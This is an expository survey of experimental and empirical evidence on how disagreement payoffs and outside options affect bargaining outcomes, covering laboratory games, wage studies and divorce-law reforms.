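In the models, a party demands more when it has a better alternative to a deal. People often split the money equally instead, sometimes even when one of them could get more by refusing. Researchers can measure this best in laboratory experiments, where they set the disagreement payoffs themselves. They also know which failed deals would have benefited both sides, whereas researchers studying used-car sales could only estimate this.

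### Equal splits below the disagreement payoff

The best-known example is a set of experiments that Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer published in 1982, which McAdams (1998) describes in a survey of experiments on law and economics. Two students, A and B, sat in a room together, and a coin toss made one of them the controller, who could choose any row of a payoff table without the other's consent. One row gave B $12 and A nothing, another gave A $11 and B nothing, and the row with the highest total gave A $4 and B $10. The students could also sign an agreement to share the money differently, and the experimenters would pay them accordingly.

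If B is the controller, the disagreement payoffs are 0 for A and 12 dollars for B. Cooperation adds 2 dollars, so Nash's solution gives 13 dollars to B and 1 dollar to A. Almost all the student pairs (23 of 24) chose the efficient row, but they did not divide the money as predicted. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991), in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, report that 12 out of 12 pairs split the 14 dollars evenly. Each controller therefore accepted 5 dollars less than the 12 dollars available by refusing. Across all versions of the experiment, some of which involved three people, more than half of the 114 bargains ended within a dollar of an even split.

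These agreements were efficient but, in money terms, not individually rational, possibly because the students bargained face to face and signed the result. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, suggest that this lack of anonymity limits how far the experiment's results apply to other settings. McAdams disagrees because the bargaining that interests lawyers is usually face to face.

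Small stakes may also have mattered. Glenn Harrison and Michael McKee ran a similar experiment in 1985 and found that when the surplus rose from 1 dollar to 2, the proportion of generous divisions fell from 9 out of 15 to 1 out of 9, though these samples are very small. They also had some subjects first bargain under a rule that required both to agree on a row. When these subjects later became controllers, 13 of 17 got at least what they could have taken alone. Having needed the other person's consent earlier may have taught them the advantage of being able to choose alone.

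### Advantages that people have earned

A controller chosen by a coin toss may not feel entitled to more money. In 1985 Hoffman and Spitzer tested this by choosing some controllers with a coin toss and others with a game of skill. They told half of each group that the winner had "earned" the right to be controller. Without this statement, 61 percent of the bargains ended in nearly even splits. With it, 50 percent did after a coin toss and 32 percent after the game. The statement had a clearer effect than the game did.

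Accounts of the last group differ on how much the controllers got. Hoffman and colleagues report that only 4 of the 22 pairs split the money exactly equally and that the controllers averaged 12.52 dollars, slightly more than the 12 they could have taken alone. Anbarci and Feltovich say the controllers averaged less than their disagreement payoff. In either case, the controllers got at most about a quarter of the 2 dollars that cooperation added, while Nash's solution would have given them half.

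Telling people that they have earned an advantage may also hint that the experimenter wants them to use it. Hoffman and colleagues therefore tried to remove the experimenter's influence. They used the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum and the other cannot refuse. Each person dividing the money took an envelope to a private corner. Most envelopes held ten 1-dollar bills and ten blank slips, and the person kept any ten items and left the rest for a stranger. A few envelopes held only blank slips, so a stranger who received no money could not be sure that anyone had been selfish. About two thirds of the 36 people left no money, and only two left exactly 5 dollars.

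This suggests that much of the generosity in other experiments comes from concern about what others will think, which makes embarrassment a plausible explanation for the 1982 controllers' behavior. It does not show that people bargain selfishly in private, because nobody in a dictator game needs another person's consent.

Hoffman and colleagues also let people earn the role of proposer in the ultimatum game by doing well on a current-events quiz. Proposers who had earned the role offered less when dividing 10 dollars, but the difference was not statistically significant when the game was presented as a sale between a buyer and a seller. *The Entitlement Effect in the Ultimatum Game* reports three larger experiments, with more than 1,250 participants in all, that failed to reproduce the effect of earning the role. These results deserve more weight than the original finding, although many economists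 had come to accept it.

Besides the right to propose, a person can earn a better payoff from refusing. Feltovich (2019), in *Is earned bargaining power more fully exploited?*, compared disagreement payoffs that subjects had earned through a task with payoffs assigned at random. In an earlier version of this work, subjects exploited their payoff more when they had earned it. The effect was statistically significant but small, so the arbitrary assignment of advantages in the laboratory probably explains only a little of people's reluctance to use them.

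### How much a better alternative is worth

When the frontier is straight and payoffs are in money, both Nash's solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution predict that a party gains 50 pence when its own disagreement payoff rises by a pound and loses 50 pence when the other party's does. Anbarci and Feltovich add the sizes of these two effects, so the predicted response is 1 and no response is 0.

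Anbarci and Feltovich first studied this question experimentally in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* (2013). They drew each subject's disagreement payoff at random, between 5 and 45 percent of the money available, and told both subjects all the amounts. When the two made simultaneous demands, as in the Nash demand game, an extra pound of disagreement payoff was worth about 20 pence to its owner. When they could exchange offers freely, it was worth about 30 pence. The other party's disagreement payoff had effects of roughly the same size in the opposite direction. Adding the sizes of the two effects gives a combined response of about 0.4 with simultaneous demands and 0.6 with free exchange of offers. Neither moderately larger stakes nor practice changed the pattern.

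Risk aversion does not explain these results well. In the standard cases that Anbarci and Feltovich analysed, it leaves the combined response at 1 or raises it. But when both disagreement payoffs are below half the money, an equal split is acceptable to both parties. Perhaps the subjects would have focused more on their alternatives if an equal split had given one of them less than disagreement would.

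The 2017 experiment tested this with 176 subjects at the University of Aberdeen, who bargained in pairs over 10 pounds. Each subject first spent five minutes converting strings of letters into numbers and earned a disagreement payoff of 15 pence for every string. One member of each pair had shorter strings, so in about a quarter of the 440 pairings one person could get more than 5 pounds by refusing. The sum of the two disagreement payoffs was always below 10 pounds, so every pair had something to gain from a deal. Among the pairs that agreed, the estimated combined responses were as follows:

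| | Simultaneous demands | Free exchange of offers |
|---|---|---|
| Both could get less than half by refusing | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| One could get more than half by refusing | 0.72 | 0.87 |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the last figure runs from 0.72 to 1.02, so it is not statistically distinguishable from 1, a full response. The other three are clearly below 1. Equal splits also became rare when one party could get more than half by refusing. Under free exchange, they made up 8 percent of agreements in that case, compared with 42 percent when both parties could get less than half by refusing. With simultaneous demands, they made up 5 percent, compared with 54 percent.

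People who knew the amounts and bargained anonymously mostly insisted on at least their disagreement payoff, which makes the controllers of 1982 look like a special case. But individual rationality had less influence on how people divided the gains above that level. Many people with a disagreement payoff of 4 pounds accepted 5, even when the other person's disagreement payoff was only 2. Nash's solution would have given them 6 pounds and the other person 4.

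An equal split also helps people coordinate. When both people make their demands at the same time, asking for 5 pounds is safer than asking for 6, because the other person is likely to think of 5 too. People who could exchange offers had less need of an obvious number, and they made more use of their alternatives. An ultimatum game experiment by Werner Güth and colleagues also suggests that people favor exact equality. Proposers chose between demanding 85 percent of the money and demanding a smaller share. They were less likely to demand 85 percent when the smaller share was exactly 50 percent than when it was 45 or 55.

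The averages may combine people who follow different rules. If everyone who split equally ignored their alternatives and everyone else responded fully, the average response under free exchange would be about 0.58, not far from the 0.68 in the table. The same calculation for simultaneous demands gives 0.46, well above the actual 0.25. So equal splits could account for most of the weak response under free exchange, but under simultaneous demands, other agreements must also have fallen short of the prediction.

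The near-full response when one party could get more than half is consistent with both Nash's solution and the "deal me out" rule from the 1989 outside option experiment. "Deal me out" would give that party exactly its alternative. Adding a pound to that alternative would then raise the party's share by a pound, and the other party's alternative would have no effect, so the two effects also add up to 1. The rules differ more clearly when neither alternative exceeds half. "Deal me out" predicts no response in that case, which is hard to reconcile with the estimate of 0.68.

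Because subjects earned their disagreement payoffs, those with better ones might also have been more determined bargainers. Anbarci and Feltovich checked for this, and found that the number of letters each person had converted had no significant effect on the division. They also controlled how hard the task was. More surprisingly, about 38 percent of the pairs making simultaneous demands failed to agree and got only their disagreement payoffs, as did 20 percent of those who could exchange offers for two minutes. Neither private information nor a lack of possible gains can explain these failures.

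### When the fallback is a lawsuit

Outside the laboratory, refusing a deal often has an uncertain outcome. Don Coursey and Linda Stanley modelled pre-trial talks in 1988 by having pairs of students divide 100 tokens. If they failed to agree, a random draw decided the case, and the trial cost them 40 tokens. Under one rule each side paid its own costs, and under another the loser paid both sides' costs. The loser-pays rule led to better settlements for the defendant only when the plaintiff had less than an even chance of winning. A bargaining model would predict this, because a plaintiff who is likely to lose is also likely to pay both sides' costs.

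In a later experiment, Stanley and Coursey decided the trial by drawing a coloured chip from an urn. More pairs settled when the students could sample more chips beforehand. Two people who know little about their chances can easily both overestimate what refusing would bring, and better evidence brings their estimates closer together. But Stanley and Coursey did not find that higher trial costs led to more settlements, although these increase the surplus.

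Stewart Schwab's 1988 experiment suggests that a fallback can affect the terms even when it should have no value as a threat. Students bargained over a labour contract that could permit or forbid the company to move work to another plant. If the contract left this out, a default rule applied, which favoured the company in one version and the union in the other. Since the parties could replace the default, in economic theory it should not affect how they divide the gains. But when the default favoured the union, union negotiators got better contracts overall and management got worse ones. The negotiators behaved as if they had to buy the right from whichever side the rule favoured. The students bargained for part of a course grade, not for money, which may have made them less careful than paid subjects.

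### What a rejected ultimatum reveals

If responders in the ultimatum game cared only about money, proposers would adjust their offers to match any change in the responder's disagreement payoff exactly. Sven Fischer, Werner Güth and Kerstin Pull tested this in 2007 with eleven different pairs of disagreement payoffs. Proposers' demands moved about 76 percent as far as the theory predicts. In a 2013 experiment by Heike Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues, proposers' offers moved 45 percent as far as predicted, and the lowest offers that responders would accept moved 55 percent as far. Both sides took the disagreement payoffs into account, but other considerations also affected their choices.

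Rejecting money that nothing else will replace looks irrational, but it need not be. Suppose Ana proposes a division of 100, and both she and Ben get nothing if he refuses. Ben dislikes being behind. Each unit by which Ana ends up ahead of him bothers him as much as losing half a unit himself. If she offers him *s*, she is ahead by 100 − 2*s*, so the offer is worth

*s* − (100 − 2*s*)/2 = 2*s* − 50

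to him. Ben does better by refusing anything below 25, so his refusal is credible.

The same preference weakens the effect of a better alternative. Suppose Ben would now get 10 by refusing, while Ana would still get nothing. If he doesn't mind being ahead, he accepts an offer when 2*s* − 50 is at least 10. The lowest offer he accepts therefore rises by only 5, to 30, although his alternative has risen by 10. It rises by less because each extra unit in the offer both gives Ben more and narrows the gap between his share and Ana's.

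A dislike of being ahead could explain how the controllers behaved in the 1982 experiment. Suppose a controller can either split the money evenly, at 7 dollars each, or take 12 dollars and leave the other student with nothing. She prefers the even split if each dollar by which she is ahead bothers her as much as losing about 42 cents. The even split is then individually rational in terms of her utility, though not in terms of money. Anbarci and Feltovich found in 2013 that a simple model in which people care about each other's payoffs could explain their main results.

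This explanation is useful only if people's preferences stay the same across situations. Otherwise, an analyst could explain any refusal by assuming that the person disliked the offer enough. A 2003 experiment by Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher shows that a dislike of unequal payoffs is not enough to explain refusals. Proposers could demand either 80 percent of the money or one alternative share. Responders rejected the 80 percent demand much more often when the alternative was half than when it was everything. The payoffs from accepting and refusing were the same in both cases, so responders also cared about what the proposer had chosen not to offer.

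A responder's minimum in one game may therefore be a poor guide to their minimum in another. Still, rejections are generally stronger evidence of preferences beyond money than of confusion about which option leaves the responder richer. Bargaining theory can account for these preferences only if the analyst includes them in the utilities before working out the disagreement point and the frontier. Subtracting a monetary alternative from a monetary payoff would miss part of what the responder gains by refusing.

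### Wages and unemployment benefits

Standard models of wage bargaining treat unemployment as the worker's fallback. Higher benefits improve that fallback, so workers should be able to negotiate higher wages. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer, Samuel Young and Josef Zweimüller tested this in *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment* (2020). They used four Austrian reforms between 1976 and 2001 that raised benefits for workers in some earnings ranges but not in others, and compared how wages changed afterwards for people in each group who already had jobs. Austria suits this test because workers who quit can also claim benefits, after a four-week wait.

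The models in the study predict that an extra dollar of benefits raises wages by 24 to 48 cents. The estimated increase was less than 1 cent, and the data ruled out anything above 3 cents. Wages were just as unresponsive among low-paid workers, workers likely to face long spells of unemployment, and people hired out of unemployment.

It may seem strange that the models predict such a large effect when most people who lose a job find another. Suppose that a worker who quits can expect to spend a tenth of the following period unemployed and the rest in a similar job. The worker gets only a tenth of the gain from employment, so the wage depends mainly on the fallback, with a weight of 0.9. An extra dollar of benefits raises the fallback by 10 cents directly. But if wages rise everywhere by *x* dollars, the next job will also pay more. The total effect is therefore

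*x* = 0.9(0.1 + 0.9*x*),

which gives an *x* of about 0.47. If workers instead got half the gain, *x* would be only 0.09. Economists usually choose a low figure for the workers' share because wages respond only weakly to a firm's profits. A higher share would bring the prediction closer to the Austrian estimate, but 9 cents is still three times the most that the data allow.

This is strong evidence against using unemployment benefits as the disagreement payoff in a simple Nash model. It is weaker evidence against the general claim that alternatives affect wages, because the model may have the wrong fallback. Robert Hall and Paul Milgrom had argued in *The Limited Influence of Unemployment on the Wage Bargain* (2008) that an employer and a worker who disagree usually continue to negotiate. The wage then depends on how much each of them loses from delay, and benefits that the worker would receive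 only after leaving have little effect.

Another explanation is the outside option principle. If a worker earns 3,000 euros a month, raising benefits from 1,500 to 1,600 does not make quitting attractive, so the wage stays the same. Social norms could produce the same result. A firm may pay everyone in the same job on the same scale, or think it unfair to pay someone more because the government changed a benefit formula.

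These explanations make different predictions about other cases. Under the outside option principle, wages should respond only to alternatives that are better than the current job. If delay is the real threat, wages should respond to strike pay or to the employer's losses from an unfilled post. A norm of equal pay should weaken the response to one worker's alternatives more than the response to a change that affects everybody in the job. The Austrian reforms changed only the value of being unemployed, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

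### Offers from other employers

A job offer is a more convincing alternative than unemployment, since a worker may well prefer it to the current job. Sydnee Caldwell and Nikolaj Harmon studied this kind of alternative in *Outside Options, Bargaining, and Wages* (2019), using Danish records of workers and their employers. People often hear about jobs from former colleagues, so Caldwell and Harmon looked at what happened when those colleagues' current employers were hiring more. Workers with such contacts were more likely to change jobs, and those who stayed tended to get higher pay. It took a smaller improvement in outside opportunities to bring a raise than a job change, as a bargaining model would predict. The gains went mainly to the more skilled half of the workforce.

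Comparing workers with and without outside offers would reveal much less, because employers make offers to productive people, whose own firms may have given them a raise anyway. The Danish design reduces this problem by using changes at other firms, but doesn't eliminate it, because those firms may be growing for reasons that also make the workers more valuable to their current employer. Caldwell and Harmon ran several checks, which pointed to information about jobs rather than a shared rise in demand.

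The Danish and Austrian results are compatible because a job offer can exceed the worker's current pay, in which case the current employer must match it to keep the worker, but an increase in benefits rarely makes unemployment better than working. The results fit the outside option principle better than a rule that gives a worker a fixed share of any improvement in any alternative. Differences between the countries and the workers could also explain the contrast, so a direct test would have to change both job offers and benefits for the same people.

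Workers must also know what they could get elsewhere. *Worker Beliefs about Outside Options* (Simon Jäger, Christopher Roth, Nina Roussille and Benjamin Schoefer, 2024) compares what German workers thought they would earn at another firm with estimates of what they would actually earn. Workers whose pay would change by 10 percent if they moved expected it to change by only about 1 percent, so those in low-paying firms tended to underestimate their alternatives. When the researchers told some of them what similar workers earned, they corrected their beliefs and became more inclined to look for another job or ask for a raise. Someone who responds weakly to a good alternative may therefore simply not have noticed it. Laboratory experiments that show participants both disagreement payoffs can't detect this.

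### Leaving a marriage without consent

Unlike benefits and job offers, a change in divorce law can alter a party's right to leave. When divorce requires mutual consent, a spouse who wants to leave has to stay married unless the other agrees. Under unilateral divorce, either spouse can end the marriage. The Coase theorem implies that the same marriages should survive under both laws if spouses can bargain freely and compensate each other. But the terms of those marriages should change in favour of whoever gains more from being able to leave.

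Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers examined this in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (2006), using the fact that American states introduced unilateral divorce at different times. They found that in states that made the change, the suicide rate among women fell by 8 to 16 percent, domestic violence fell by roughly 30 percent, and the number of women murdered by their partners fell by 10 percent. One interpretation is that a spouse who can credibly threaten to leave no longer has to accept violence, even if she stays. However, the law may also have helped by letting people leave violent marriages, and statewide totals can't separate these two effects.

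The evidence on violence is weaker than the evidence on suicide. It comes from two national surveys, in 1976 and 1985, and most of the reforms happened before the first survey. The comparison therefore relies on the effects building up over many years. Suicide records cover every year, so researchers can compare each state before and after its own reform.

Andrew Goodman-Bacon later questioned the statistical method too, using the suicide data as an example in *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing* (2021). The usual calculation partly compares states that reformed late with states that had already reformed. If suicides in the earlier states are still falling because of their own reforms, the later reforms look less effective than they were. Goodman-Bacon found that this pulled the estimate towards zero, so his criticism affects the size of the estimate more than its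 direction.

Results from other countries conflict. *Domestic Violence and Divorce Law* (Pablo Brassiolo, 2016) reports that violence between spouses fell after Spain made divorce easier in 2005, including among couples who stayed married. The fall among those couples is better evidence of a change in bargaining than a fall across all couples would be. But *Divorce Laws and Intimate Partner Violence* (Aixa García-Ramos, 2021) reports that violence increased after Mexican states introduced unilateral divorce. A right to leave improves a spouse's position only if she can afford to leave and can survive the attempt. A husband who expects to lose control may become more violent before she goes, and a disagreement payoff that counts only her life after the divorce omits that danger.
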